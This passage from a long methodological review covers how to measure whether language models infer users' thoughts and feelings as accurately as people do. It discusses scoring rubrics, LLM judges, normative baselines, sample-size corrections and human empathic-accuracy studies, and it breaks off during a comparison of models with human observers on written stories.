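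Some of the errors come from missing context. One user thought that something would be "quite hard to do in some kind of ai system", and the designer guessed "its technically hard to detect pedestrians". The judges, who knew what the interview was about, scored the guess 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the embedding model scored it 0.16. Giving too much credit is a worse error for a benchmark. When a user and a designer were both thinking about driving but had different ideas about it, the judges tended to give 0 and the embedding models gave some credit, which a language model being tested could earn just by staying on topic.

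*Computational Modeling of Thought-Feeling Accuracy Using Sentence Embeddings*, the largest test so far, compares 14 models with human coders on more than 29,000 pairs from ten earlier studies. The preliminary results show strong associations overall but more disagreement where accuracy is low, which may be the same weakness. Embeddings therefore look useful for comparing large groups of inferences, but less useful for deciding whether a particular inference was wrong.

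### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read the whole conversation before scoring an inference, so it should have less trouble with the pedestrians. Researchers can also give it the same instructions they give human judges, or a more detailed rubric.

Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, used a rubric with three parts. Their benchmark draws on conversations about counselling, emotional support and charity donations. Nine annotators wrote down what they thought a speaker believed, wanted or felt, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the inferences of 13 other models with what the annotators had written. It gave each inference 0 to 3 points for each of the following:

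- **Proposition:** whether both make the same basic claim about the person's state of mind.
- **Cause:** whether both trace it to the same thing in the conversation.
- **Specificity:** whether both are equally detailed.

The three parts show how an inference falls short, which a single mark on the Ickes scale cannot. All 13 models did best on cause, and all but one did worst on specificity. They tended to identify the same moments in a conversation as the annotators, but to describe the person's state of mind in more general terms, typically something like "anxious about the trip".

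Adding the parts together is a mistake, though. Suppose the packing-list user had mentioned the pills, and a model inferred "relaxed, sure they'll remember their pills". The proposition is the opposite of the truth and gets 0, but the inference concerns the same thing as the user's report and is just as detailed, so it could get 3 for cause and 3 for specificity. Its total would be 6 out of 9, higher than the average of 5.63 for the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. A judge using the Ickes scale would give it 0. The simplest remedy is to award points for cause and specificity only when the proposition is at least roughly right.

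The rubric also needs a baseline. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.87 out of 9, or 43%, but when choosing the correct state of mind from four options, it was right only 27% to 35% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Trouble with the multiple-choice format may explain some of the gap, but inferences scored against the wrong reports would probably also have earned a good many points.

The annotators' texts are third-party labels, so even a perfect score would show only that a model interprets people the way other observers do. The rubric would need some changes to work with self-reports, because users often report a worry that nothing in the conversation caused, leaving no cause to match.

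The choice of scorer affected the ranking too. Yadav and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the embeddings of two texts. Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on BERTScore but fifth with the LLM judge. The researchers describe the judge's scores as exploratory because they did not compare the judge with human raters. For the same reason, it is unclear which ranking is better.

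### Checking the judge against people

A judge can be good at a related task but bad at comparing an inference with a self-report. The models in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed closely with experts about how empathic a reply was, but they never had to make that comparison.

To validate an LLM judge, a researcher could take about 300 pairs, including good and bad inferences, mismatched pairs, and inferences by both people and models. At least three people score each pair without knowing who wrote the inference. The researcher first measures how well these raters agree with one another, then checks whether the LLM judge agrees with each of them about as well as the other raters do. Weighted kappa is a suitable measure of agreement because it treats a 0 in place of a 2 as a bigger mistake than a 1 in place of a 2. If the researcher adjusts the judge's instructions, the final check needs pairs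 that weren't used to make the adjustments.

The raters' agreement limits how well the LLM judge can score. *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (2024) found that people disagreed widely on a related task, rating how similar two personal stories are in terms of empathy. If raters cannot agree whether "anxious about the trip" matches the report about the pills, a low score for the judge may be due more to the scale than to the judge. The first thing to try would be clearer instructions with examples of each mark.

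An LLM judge can agree closely with human raters overall and still favour one kind of perceiver. Language models tend to write longer and more fluent inferences than people do, and the judge may give those inferences higher marks. Suppose it scores people's inferences exactly as the human raters do but gives models an extra 0.3 points out of 2 on average. The models gain 15 percentage points, which could easily reverse a comparison with people, while the correlation with the human raters might still be high. The researcher should therefore compare the average marks of the LLM judge and the human raters separately for each model and for people. Limiting every inference to one short sentence would also help, and would stop perceivers from listing five possible feelings to raise the chance that one matches.

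The judge may also be biased towards inferences that sound plausible. If a user asks for a packing list, a judge that has read the request may give credit for "looking forward to a holiday" even though the user reported something else. Yadav and colleagues guard against this by telling the judge to treat the human text as correct and to use the conversation only for context.

Researchers should also run the judge several times on the same pairs, since a score that changes from run to run cannot be trusted. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) propose a framework for this kind of check in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* They had three models repeatedly assess callers' states from call-centre conversations, then compared the results within and between models. Only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria. Some of the others were stable when averaged but not as individual scores.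 Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that such measures can be useful for studying many conversations afterwards, but not for deciding how to respond to a particular user. Likewise, an LLM judge's average score over a thousand inferences may be steady even when its scores for single inferences are not.

A repeatable score can still be wrong. A judge that gave every inference a 1 would be perfectly repeatable but useless, and one that over-rewarded fluent writing could make the same mistake on every run. Averaging more runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent error. Asking a second model is a somewhat better test, although models that have learned from much the same text may well share the same biases. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures. Its repeatability over ten runs was between 0.95 and 0.98,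 while its correlations with people's ratings were between 0.76 and 0.87. Those people were also judging the public figures from the outside, so the correlations don't show how well ChatGPT-4 would have matched what the public figures said about themselves.

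## Making a fair comparison between models and people

A model can outscore people without understanding the targets any better. The higher score may come from better knowledge of how people usually feel, or from having more information about the targets. A researcher has to rule out both explanations before treating the score as evidence of better understanding.

### Subtracting the typical answer

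Most of the difficulty comes from normative accuracy. Suppose a company announces job cuts, and one of its employees asks a chatbot for help with their CV. Other employees in the same position rate their feelings from 0 to 10, and on average report anxiety 8, sadness 5, anger 3 and joy 1. This user reports anxiety 6, sadness 3, anger 7 and joy 1, because a manager had promised their job was safe.

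A perceiver who gave the typical answer without reading the user's message would still get a correlation of about 0.52 with the user's ratings, despite missing the user's strongest feeling, anger.

To isolate distinctive accuracy, researchers subtract the typical ratings from both the user's ratings and the perceiver's, then correlate the differences. The user's ratings become −2, −2, +4 and 0. The typical answer becomes four zeros, so its correlation with the user's ratings is undefined.

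| Perceiver | Anxiety | Sadness | Anger | Joy | Correlation before subtracting | Correlation after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the typical answer | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.52 | Undefined |
| Spots the anger, misjudges the rest | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Moves halfway from typical to this user | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Exaggerates the typical answer | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.34 | −0.98 |

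Before subtraction, the typical answer scores higher than the perceiver who noticed that the user was angry. A model trained on many accounts of people losing their jobs could outscore human perceivers by giving the typical answer. The perceiver in the last row is wrong about everything that sets this user apart, but still gets a positive score before subtraction.

Personality researchers combine many targets in what they call the Social Accuracy Model, which *Who Did I Swipe On?* applies to online dating. It estimates both kinds of accuracy at once:

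perceiver's rating = constant + normative × typical rating + distinctive × (target's rating − typical rating) + error

The typical answer gets 1 for normative accuracy and 0 for distinctive accuracy, while the perceiver who moved halfway gets 1 and 0.5.

Researchers still have to decide whose average to subtract. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, used separate averages for men and women because the typical profile can differ between them. For a chatbot, the test is harder if the average includes only people who made a similar request, as with mismatched reports. Researchers should also leave the target's own report out of the average, or in a small sample they will subtract part of what they are trying to measure. They cannot subtract one sentence from another, so for written inferences they should use the mismatched-pairs baseline instead.

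### How far stereotypes can take a perceiver

People also get much of their accuracy from knowing what is typical. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Between the Minds*, showed 161 students video interviews with women who had recently had their first child. Each student watched about 12 of the 14 women and inferred four thoughts for each. Six coders scored the inferences on Ickes's three-point scale, and a different group rated how typical each thought and inference was of a new mother. This group rated a thought about how exhausting newborns are as very typical, and gave a lower rating to one woman's sadness that she had lost her old self.

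The students averaged 24 out of 100. The average was 20 when the researchers paired the students' inferences with other thoughts by the same woman, and 17 when they paired them with thoughts by other women. So about two-thirds of the students' score didn't depend on which new mother they were describing. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the accuracy was largely stereotype accuracy. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because they calculated the baselines from small subsamples, and four coders instead of six scored the mismatched pairs.

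The more stereotypical an inference was, the more accurate it tended to be, especially when the woman's thought was itself stereotypical. For such thoughts, the statistical model predicted a score of about 35 for a highly stereotypical inference and 18 for an unstereotypical one. For unstereotypical thoughts, the predicted scores were closer, at 25 and 21. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how easy each thought was to infer from the video.

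If a language model scored 30 on these interviews, it would beat the students, but it could have done so just by having a better stereotype of new mothers. A benchmark should report accuracy separately for thoughts that are unusual for new mothers, like the sadness about the lost self, because those could show whether the model is doing more than applying a stereotype.

### One person or a crowd

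A model's single answer may be closer to the average of many people's answers than to one person's. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, by the psychologist Mark Thornton, argues that this is why people often prefer models' empathic replies to human ones. Thornton compares the effect, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, to what Francis Galton observed at a livestock fair in 1906, when hundreds of people guessed an animal's weight and their average was very close. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, by Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, offers a related explanation, that models have learned one popular template and keep using it.

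Both arguments are about models' replies, but the statistics also apply to inferences. If 25 people each misjudge a user's anxiety by about 20 points out of 100, and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about 4 points (20 ÷ √25). As with repeated runs of an LLM judge, averaging does not remove errors that all 25 share.

In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with people, individually and in groups, on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for the person's state of mind. GPT-4o got 90% right, compared with 71% for the average person, and outscored even people near the top of the human range. The researchers then took the most common answer from groups of 5 to 90 people or GPT-4o runs. Using a statistical model, they estimated accuracy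 at 99.8% for groups of people and 95.9% for groups of runs. Larger groups greatly improved people's accuracy but barely improved GPT-4o's, presumably because its runs kept making the same mistakes.

The model scored higher than individuals but lower than crowds. The crowds' result is less impressive than it looks because the test scores answers against a key instead of self-reports. Keys for tests like this tend to depend partly on what most people answer, so a majority vote is likely to do well largely because of how the key was made. When the standard is one user's own report, a crowd can agree on the typical feeling and still be wrong about that user.

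The right comparison depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to confide in a friend or a chatbot needs to know how the model compares with one person. To show that models can find things in a conversation that people can't, a study has to compare the model with the pooled answers of many people, because these give a better idea of how much the conversation reveals. Ideally a study reports both comparisons and also pools several runs of the model. Ratings and labels are easy to pool. For written inferences, a researcher could use the one most similar to the others in the group.

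### Giving both sides the same information

A model usually reads a transcript, while the people in most older studies watched a video. Hodges and Kezer summarise two experiments that tested how accuracy changes when people get only part of the information in a video. In both, people who only heard the speaker did about as well as people who also saw them, and people who saw the speaker without intelligible words did much worse. In the second experiment, by Hall and Schmid Mast, people who got only a transcript did better than those with only the picture but worse than those who could hear the speaker. A model that matches video-watchers from a transcript has therefore done so with less information. If a model beats only transcript-readers, it is not necessarily more accurate than people who could hear the conversation.

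The order of the material also matters. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment by Gesn and Ickes in which people watched an interview either in its original order or in scrambled pieces. Those who saw the original order inferred thoughts more accurately, but only thoughts that fitted the conversation. Giving either the model or the people the whole chat and the other a single message would be unfair. Both must also stop reading at the same point, because a later message such as "that's not what I meant" reveals what the user thought of the previous answer.

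A fair comparison also depends on how well the person making the inferences knows the target. In studies that Lewis and colleagues cite, male friends inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did, and dating partners did better than friends. A model that reads one conversation should be compared with strangers. An assistant that remembers months of chats should be compared with people who know the user, or with strangers who have read the same chats. Lubrano and colleagues include an optional mode that gives models the user's pre-conversation mood ratings and a psychological profile. People compared with models in that mode would need the same material.

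### Instructions, effort and incentives

A single sentence of instruction can change how people judge others. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, perceivers randomly assigned an instruction to form accurate impressions of other people's personalities showed more distinctive agreement with the targets, and less normative agreement, than perceivers with no stated goal. The experiment was about personality, not passing feelings, but it is a good reason to give people and models the same wording. If the model's prompt asks for "this user's specific feelings" and the people's form asks what the user "might be feeling", the wording alone gives the model an advantage in distinctive accuracy.

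Examples are part of the instructions, so giving them only to the model can make the comparison unfair. In half of GPT-4o's runs, Akben and colleagues first showed it ten photographs with the correct answers, which the human test-takers had not received. The examples made little difference here (91% correct with them, 89% without), but they could matter more when the task is unfamiliar. Models also gain a subtler advantage when researchers try several prompts and publish the best one, because nobody rewrites the human participants' instructions until their scores improve. Researchers should choose the prompt using conversations that are not in the test, and should pilot the human instructions as well.

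People also need a reason to try. Students who get the same course credit however accurate they are may just write "fine" for the twelfth target, while the model is as thorough at the end as at the beginning. A bonus for accuracy, shorter sessions and enough time for people to reread the transcript would make the comparison fairer.

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers to check how well the humans did before admiring the AI. In one of his examples, raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, compared with 22% of the answers doctors had posted on Reddit. The doctors' posts are a reasonable benchmark for forum answers, but they hardly show what doctors can do in a consultation.

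### Test material the model has already seen

A model's training data may include the test, especially an old test whose questions and answers have been online for years. Akben and colleagues also used a newer, multiracial version of the eyes test. GPT-4o's score fell from 90% on the older version to 83% on the newer one, and people's fell from 71% to 62%, so GPT-4o's lead was about the same. This is some evidence that its lead did not come from memorized answers.

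A benchmark's answers are less likely to be in a model's training data if they are self-reports, because these aren't online until the researchers publish them. The conversations may be more likely to be in the training data. If a model was trained on a social media post together with the author's later comments on it, the model has more information than a person who reads only the post.

Lubrano and colleagues ask developers not to train on their published data, but they cannot enforce this. A safer approach is to keep some of the self-reports private and add new conversations regularly. A model that does much better on the old conversations than on equally difficult new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

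### Counting people instead of conversations

Two hundred conversations from only 11 people, as in AttuneBench, contain much less information than 200 conversations from 200 people. Someone who hides their feelings in one conversation will probably do so in the next, so a model that misreads them once will probably misread them again.

The standard correction is:

effective sample = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

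N is the number of conversations and m is the number per person. The within-person correlation, r, measures how much more alike a model's scores are for two conversations with the same person than for conversations with different people. With 200 conversations and 11 people, m is about 18.2. The effective sample is then about 74 conversations (200 ÷ 2.72) if r is 0.1, and about 32 (200 ÷ 6.15) if r is 0.3. For a model that gets half of its inferences right, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points with 200 independent conversations, 11 with 74 and 17 with 32.

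| Design | Conversations | Effective sample, r = 0.1 | Effective sample, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 people, about 18 conversations each | 200 | 74 | 32 |
| 11 people, 100 conversations each | 1,100 | 101 | 36 |
| 50 people, 4 conversations each | 200 | 154 | 105 |
| 200 people, 1 conversation each | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Collecting 900 more conversations from the same 11 people would add very little, because the effective sample size can't exceed 11 ÷ r. That limit is 110 if r is 0.1 and about 37 if r is 0.3. The same limit applies to asking each person about more moments or more emotions, so a researcher with money left over should nearly always spend it on recruiting more people.

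The formula assumes that everyone contributes equally, but AttuneBench participants contributed between 2 and 50 conversations each, and three of them account for 128 of the 200. Allowing for this reduces the effective sample to about 49 at a within-person correlation of 0.1 and 19 at 0.3. Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge that treating the conversations as independent may overstate the effective sample size. Resampling participants instead of single conversations would give more accurate error bars, although with only 11 people they would still be rough.

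In Hodges and Kezer's experiment, about 8% of the variation in accuracy was between targets, so r was close to 0.1. Lewis and colleagues found almost no variation between targets. But each study's targets came from a single group, and r may be larger for chatbot users, who differ from one another much more than 14 new mothers do. It may be smaller when two perceivers read the same conversations and the researcher analyses the difference between their scores, because a user who is hard for one to read is often hard for the other. Researchers should estimate r from the benchmark's own data for each comparison they report.

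Running a model a hundred times on the same 36 photographs measures precisely how that model does on those photographs, but it adds no new faces or models to the sample.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did the researchers score inferences against the targets' own reports, or against an answer key or third-party labels?
- What would a perceiver score by giving the typical answer every time?
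- Who were the human perceivers, and did they have any reason to try hard?
- Did the model compete with individuals, with pooled answers or with both?
- Did people and models get the same part of the conversation, the same background on the target and the same instructions?
- Could the model have seen the test during training?
- How many different targets were there, and do the error bars allow for several conversations with the same person?

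## How accurate human perceivers are

On Ickes's three-point scale, where 100% would mean that every inference was essentially right, people usually score between 20% and 30%. In an interview for *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (Bye, 2011), Ickes put the average at about 20% for two strangers and about 30% for close friends. Married couples do about as well as friends or slightly better. Perceivers who have only stereotypes and the general theme of the conversation to work from score about 5%.

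Hardly anyone scores above 60%. Ickes thinks this is partly because people don't reveal everything on their minds. He also suspects that evolution selected against perfect mind readers, because someone fully aware of everyone's needs might give away what their own children needed, but he doesn't know how to test this. Another explanation is that imperfect self-reports and disagreements among judges lower every perceiver's score. A model that scored 65% would outperform nearly everyone, but nobody knows how much higher a score is possible.

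### Strangers, friends and couples

In 1992, Ickes and Linda Stinson found that pairs of male friends were more accurate than pairs of male strangers. The friends also talked more and were more alike in how sociable they were, but neither difference explained their advantage. It came mainly from what they already knew about each other's lives, which helped when a friend was thinking about an event in another place or time. For example, if the packing-list user is thinking about a trip on which they lost their pills, a friend who heard about that trip is far more likely than a stranger to guess it.

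Hinnekens and colleagues filmed couples who had been together for 12 years on average. Most were happy, with an average satisfaction of about 40 on a scale from 6 to 45. One partner chose a problem for the couple to discuss from a list of common ones, such as trust or money. Both partners then watched the video in separate rooms. Each time it stopped, they could replay the last ten seconds before typing their own thought and feeling and guessing their partner's.

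| Perceivers | Inferring their partner's | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 men | Thoughts | 20.33% | 11.70 | 0–55% |
| 155 women | Thoughts | 19.27% | 11.66 | 0–48% |
| 155 men | Feelings | 21.29% | 12.15 | 0–68% |
| 155 women | Feelings | 21.56% | 12.23 | 0–52% |

The margin of error on each average is about two percentage points, so men and women did equally well. Individuals differed much more, although some of that spread is noise because each person had only about seven stops.

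These couples did no better than the strangers in Ickes's summary. They were disagreeing, which may have left them less attention for their partner's thoughts. The test was also harder in one respect, because the video stopped at fixed intervals rather than at moments the partner remembered. No strangers took the same test, so we can't tell how much the 12 years together helped.

In an encyclopedia entry on empathic accuracy, Ickes and Schmid Mast found no consistent support for the belief that longer-married couples read each other better than newlyweds. Accuracy probably improves a lot as people first get to know each other, and much less later.

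### Words, voice and face

*Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) provides the most useful human scores for testing a language model, because some of its perceivers had only a transcript. Hall and Schmid Mast filmed pairs of students arguing about which films of the past ten years were most influential. The student who got more of their choices onto the final list won $2. Each target then watched the recording and reported their thoughts and feelings.

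The researchers selected 16 of these moments from six targets. Half were mostly thoughts, such as "Stop going so fast", and half were mostly feelings, such as "bored". Another 197 students received the excerpts, which averaged 28 seconds, as full video, sound only, silent video or a transcript. Some had to infer both thoughts and feelings, which is the usual instruction, and others only thoughts or only feelings. The table gives their scores as a percentage of the 32 points available.

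| Material | Infer thoughts and feelings | Infer thoughts | Infer feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 28% | 23% | 28% |
| Sound only | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Transcript | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Silent video | 13% | 15% | 17% |

Under the usual instruction, perceivers who could hear but not see the target were almost as accurate as those who could do both, while those who had only the transcript were about nine percentage points less accurate. Each group had only 11 to 24 people, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Even the gap between the transcript and the silent video was not statistically significant under the usual instruction. Taken together, the three versions that contained words led to clearly higher accuracy than the silent video, which is stronger evidence that words help.

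The scores for individual moments also suggest that perceivers relied mainly on words. Under the usual instruction, moments that were easy to read from the full video were nearly always easy to read from the transcript too, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between full video and silent video was only 0.33. It was 0.47 among perceivers who had to infer only feelings, who may have paid more attention to faces and posture.

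Gesn and Ickes filtered the sound in their 1999 experiment instead of turning it off, so the perceivers who did badly without intelligible words could still hear the tone of voice. Hall and Schmid Mast point out that filtered speech is frustrating to listen to and may have distracted people, which is one reason they used transcripts.

Both experiments could exaggerate the importance of words. Targets hear themselves talking when they watch the recording, and may report thoughts that resemble what they said. Hall and Schmid Mast consider this unlikely because they told targets to report only what they remembered from the conversation itself, but they can't rule it out. The risk may be greater with chatbot users who reread a chat log, because the log contains only words.

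*Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) went further and argued from five experiments that people detect emotions more accurately from the voice alone than from voice and picture together. This advantage is doubtful. Kraus also compared the pattern of perceivers' ratings across emotions with the pattern of the targets' ratings, and in three of the experiments this method showed no significant difference between the two conditions. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018) reanalysed all five experiments and concluded that the advantage was too slight to matter in practice. Seeing the speaker as well as hearing them seems to add little accuracy, but there is no good reason to think that it makes people less accurate.

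### Targets who are easy to read

A high score may depend more on the target than on the perceiver. Hodges and Kezer call a thought "transparent" if it resembles what the target is saying at that moment, and perceivers in past studies generally did better on transparent thoughts. People can be hard to read without hiding anything, because they may be thinking about what to say next or what to have for dinner.

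Expressive people are also easier to read. In one study that Rum and Perry reviewed, 30 people with schizophrenia and 22 people without it watched videos of others telling emotional stories. Both groups were more accurate about highly expressive speakers, but the improvement was smaller for the people with schizophrenia. In a student poster on friends, Reingold (2023) also names how clearly people express themselves as a key predictor of accuracy.

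Chatbot users also vary in how easy their feelings and intentions are to infer. Someone who writes three paragraphs about a break-up reveals far more than someone who types "packing list Lisbon 5 days hand luggage". A benchmark of emotional support conversations will therefore probably produce higher scores than one of everyday requests, for both people and models.

### Practice, feedback and payment

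In 1995, Marangoni, Garcia, Ickes and Teng tested whether people get better at reading a particular person. Perceivers watched videos of three clients in psychotherapy sessions and tried to infer 30 of each client's thoughts or feelings. Accuracy generally improved as perceivers saw more of a client, and it improved faster when the researchers told them what the client had been thinking or feeling. Ickes told Bye that this feedback raised accuracy for a particular person by about 10% on average within one session.

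Perceivers who were good at reading one client also tended to be good at reading the others. Some people therefore seem to have more of this skill, although Ickes and Schmid Mast found no consistent evidence of "empathic superstars" who read others perfectly.

Trainee therapists can also learn from feedback. Barone and Hutchings (2005), in *Increasing empathic accuracy through practice and feedback in a clinical interviewing course*, had graduate psychology students watch short video clips of a therapy session and infer what the client was thinking and feeling. One group practised with feedback throughout the semester and a control group did not. Both groups improved at inferring feelings, partly because the second test was easier, but the feedback group was more accurate at the end. Experienced therapists might do better with their own clients, whom they have known for months and who can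 correct them.

Paying people for accuracy also helps, at least on this kind of test. In Klein and Hodges's *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy* (2001), students watched videos of other students talking about academic problems. Payment improved the scores of both men and women and removed the difference between them. Without payment, women did better only if they had first answered questions about how much sympathy they felt for the person in the video. The women's advantage therefore probably came from motivation.

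Hall, Blanch and colleagues (2009), in *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity*, ran 11 experiments with 1,369 students to test whether trying harder makes people more accurate. They offered some students money, urged others to try hard, and warned others that there would be a test. None of this improved performance on tests that involved nonverbal cues, perhaps because people interpret faces and gestures largely without thinking. But motivated students did remember more of what a person had said.

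Remembering someone's words differs from inferring their thoughts, but a perceiver who reads a transcript has only the words to infer from. Paying perceivers may therefore affect their accuracy more in a test based on chats than in one based on photographs of faces.

### Not wanting to know

Couples are sometimes better off not knowing what their partner is thinking. In *When the Head Protects the Heart*, Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone (1995) had dating couples rate other people's attractiveness together and then infer each other's thoughts and feelings from a video of the session. People were least accurate when they were close to their partner, felt insecure about the relationship and had been rating very attractive members of the opposite sex. Accuracy fell as people found the situation more threatening.

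However, in a similar experiment reported in *When accuracy hurts* (Simpson, Ickes and Grich, 1999), people who were highly anxious about their relationships were more accurate in the threatening situation. People can also be motivated to understand a partner they want to change. An earlier analysis by Hinnekens and colleagues found that some forms of demanding behaviour during a conflict were associated with greater accuracy.

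Hostility can make people less accurate. Ickes told Bye about a study in which married men watched a woman tell a male therapist about problems in her marriage. When she became distraught, men who did not abuse their wives tended to report sympathy, and those who felt more of it were more accurate. Abusive men reported contempt and were much less accurate. They had a strong directional bias, tending to believe that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men.

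A language model has no relationship to protect, so comparing it with a boyfriend worried about his relationship would tell us little about the model's skill. Strangers are a better comparison. If researchers use friends or partners, they should avoid conversations in which the user complains about that friend or partner.

### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding somebody is to put yourself in their shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described experiments testing this advice to 336 online workers and asked them to predict the results. About 68% expected people who imagined the other person's perspective to be more accurate than people who received no such instruction. Another 16% expected them to be less accurate, and 16% expected no difference.

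In 25 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, and predicted which films, jokes or activities their partner would like. Imagining the other person's perspective did not reliably improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it overall. It did make participants less likely to assume that others thought as they did, but the assumptions they made instead were no more accurate.

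People who stop assuming that others are like them may judge those others more or less accurately, depending on how alike they are. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences better by giving their own. A couple who both love horror films will predict each other's taste less accurately if each tries to imagine how the other's might differ.

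In the final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining their perspective again did not. Eyal and colleagues conclude that people need to get new information, not just rethink what they already know. The tasks were mostly about expressions and preferences, so the results might not fully apply to passing thoughts, but the same reasoning holds for the packing-list user. A friend could spend ten minutes imagining what it is like to travel alone and never think of the medication, but might learn about it by asking "Is anything worrying you about the trip?"

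A chatbot can also ask the user questions, which complicates comparing it with human perceivers. If only the model may do so before making its inference, it could score higher because of what the user told it. Researchers should either allow both to ask questions or allow neither to.

People are also poor judges of their own accuracy. In some of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, imagining the other person's perspective made participants more confident without making them more accurate. Zaki et al. note that people's ratings of their own empathy have not consistently predicted how accurate they are. In a study that Rum and Perry reviewed, scores on an empathy questionnaire were not significantly associated with measured accuracy, either in 145 people with schizophrenia or in 45 people without it.

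A researcher who wants to compare a model with perceptive people would therefore do better to select them with a short test than to ask who is perceptive. Candidates would be tested on conversations for which self-reports exist, and those who did well would then be compared with the model on different conversations. Therapists and other professionals would need the same test, because their job titles don't show how accurate they are.

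### Choosing a human baseline

Human accuracy depends on how well the perceivers know the target, what information they have and what they stand to gain from being accurate, so a benchmark has to report all three. Without those details, if a model scores 25% and people score 20%, the people could be the target's close friends or unmotivated students reading a transcript.

Percentages from different studies can't be compared directly either, because some thoughts are easier to guess by luck than others. When Hall and Schmid Mast rearranged the answers of 17 participants so that they no longer matched the right moments, their average score was 6%. The students who scored 28% from the full video were about 22 percentage points above that baseline. A thought like "Stop going so fast" fits very few other moments, but the new mothers in the study by Lewis and colleagues were all talking about having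 a baby, so an inference about one could easily fit another. A score of 28% in that study would be a weaker measure of how well a perceiver had understood a particular woman.

The right baseline for a chatbot that knows only the text of one conversation is a group of strangers who read the same text, stop at the same point and earn a bonus for accuracy. They should get feedback on their answers only if the model does. The closest published result comes from Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, in which the 64 people who read transcripts scored about 20% on average. That figure is a useful guide to what to expect, but a higher score on a different test wouldn't show that a model had beaten it. The targets in that experiment were speaking, and the transcripts left out their voices, which would have helped readers. Chatbot users know that the chatbot will get only text, so they may spell out more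 of what they mean, but they also often type bare instructions that reveal very little. Researchers need to test people on the benchmark's own conversations to find out which matters more.

An assistant with a long memory needs two baselines. One is strangers who have read everything the assistant has stored about the user, including the user's corrections of the assistant, since those are feedback. Comparing the assistant with these strangers tests whether it makes better use of the same information than they do. Reading months of chats takes hours, so researchers would have to pay the strangers for their time as well as for accuracy.

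The other baseline is a close friend or partner of the user, who reads the current conversation and relies on memory for the rest. This tests whether the assistant understands the user as well as the people in their life do. Ickes's figure of about 30% for close friends is the nearest guide, although the couples in conflict scored only about 20%. The friend and the assistant will have different information, as they should in this comparison. The friend may have been there when the user lost their pills on a school trip, while the assistant may have helped replace a prescription last winter, which the user never mentioned to anyone else.

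## How accurately models infer feelings

Language models infer feelings from life stories and social media posts about as accurately as human observers do, and sometimes more accurately. They score low in chats, the setting that matters most for a chatbot, and the only comparison with people there is too small to show whether models or people are more accurate. This evidence comes from four studies from 2025 and 2026 that compared models' inferences with what the people being judged said they felt.

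### Stories told on camera

In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave three models transcripts of videos in which people described emotional events from their own lives. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The researchers compared how accurately the models and 127 students inferred the speakers' feelings. Some students read the same transcripts, while others watched the videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately.

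The models did this using only the words, while students who watched the videos could also see faces and hear voices. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, people who heard the speaker scored about nine percentage points higher than people who had only a transcript.

Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can support accurate inferences, and that people may not make full use of them. Another possible explanation for the models outperforming the students is that a model draws on the writing of millions of people, which may give it the advantage a crowd has over one person. Comparing the models with the students' average answer for each story would test this.

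Much of the models' score may also come from normative accuracy, which is knowing how people usually feel in a given situation. The topic alone, such as a parent's funeral, often suggests the feeling.

In the preprint, *Reading Between the Lines*, the researchers asked whether models demonstrate "empathic accuracy". In the published abstract, they ask about the models' "accuracy in emotional-appraisal" and use "empathic accuracy" only for the students, although the title still uses it for the comparison between the two. They note in both versions that empathic accuracy in humans is often linked to emotion and motivation, which is presumably why they changed the wording. The distinction doesn't matter under Ickes's definition, which covers any route to an accurate inference.

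### Stories in writing

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of written stories, found that models were better than people at some judgements and worse at others. In the study, 1,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each described a recent emotional event. They rated the strength of their positive and negative feelings from 1 to 7 and ticked every emotion they had felt. For 500 of the stories, five strangers read the text and guessed the storyteller's answers. Six models did the same task, and the researchers told both models and strangers to imagine themselves in the storyteller's position.

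The table shows F1 for the emotion labels, calculated for each story and then averaged, and the typical error in the intensity ratings as a share of the scale. Higher F1 and lower error are better.

| Perceiver | Negative labels (F1) | Positive labels (F1) | Negative intensity (error) | Positive intensity (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single observers | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
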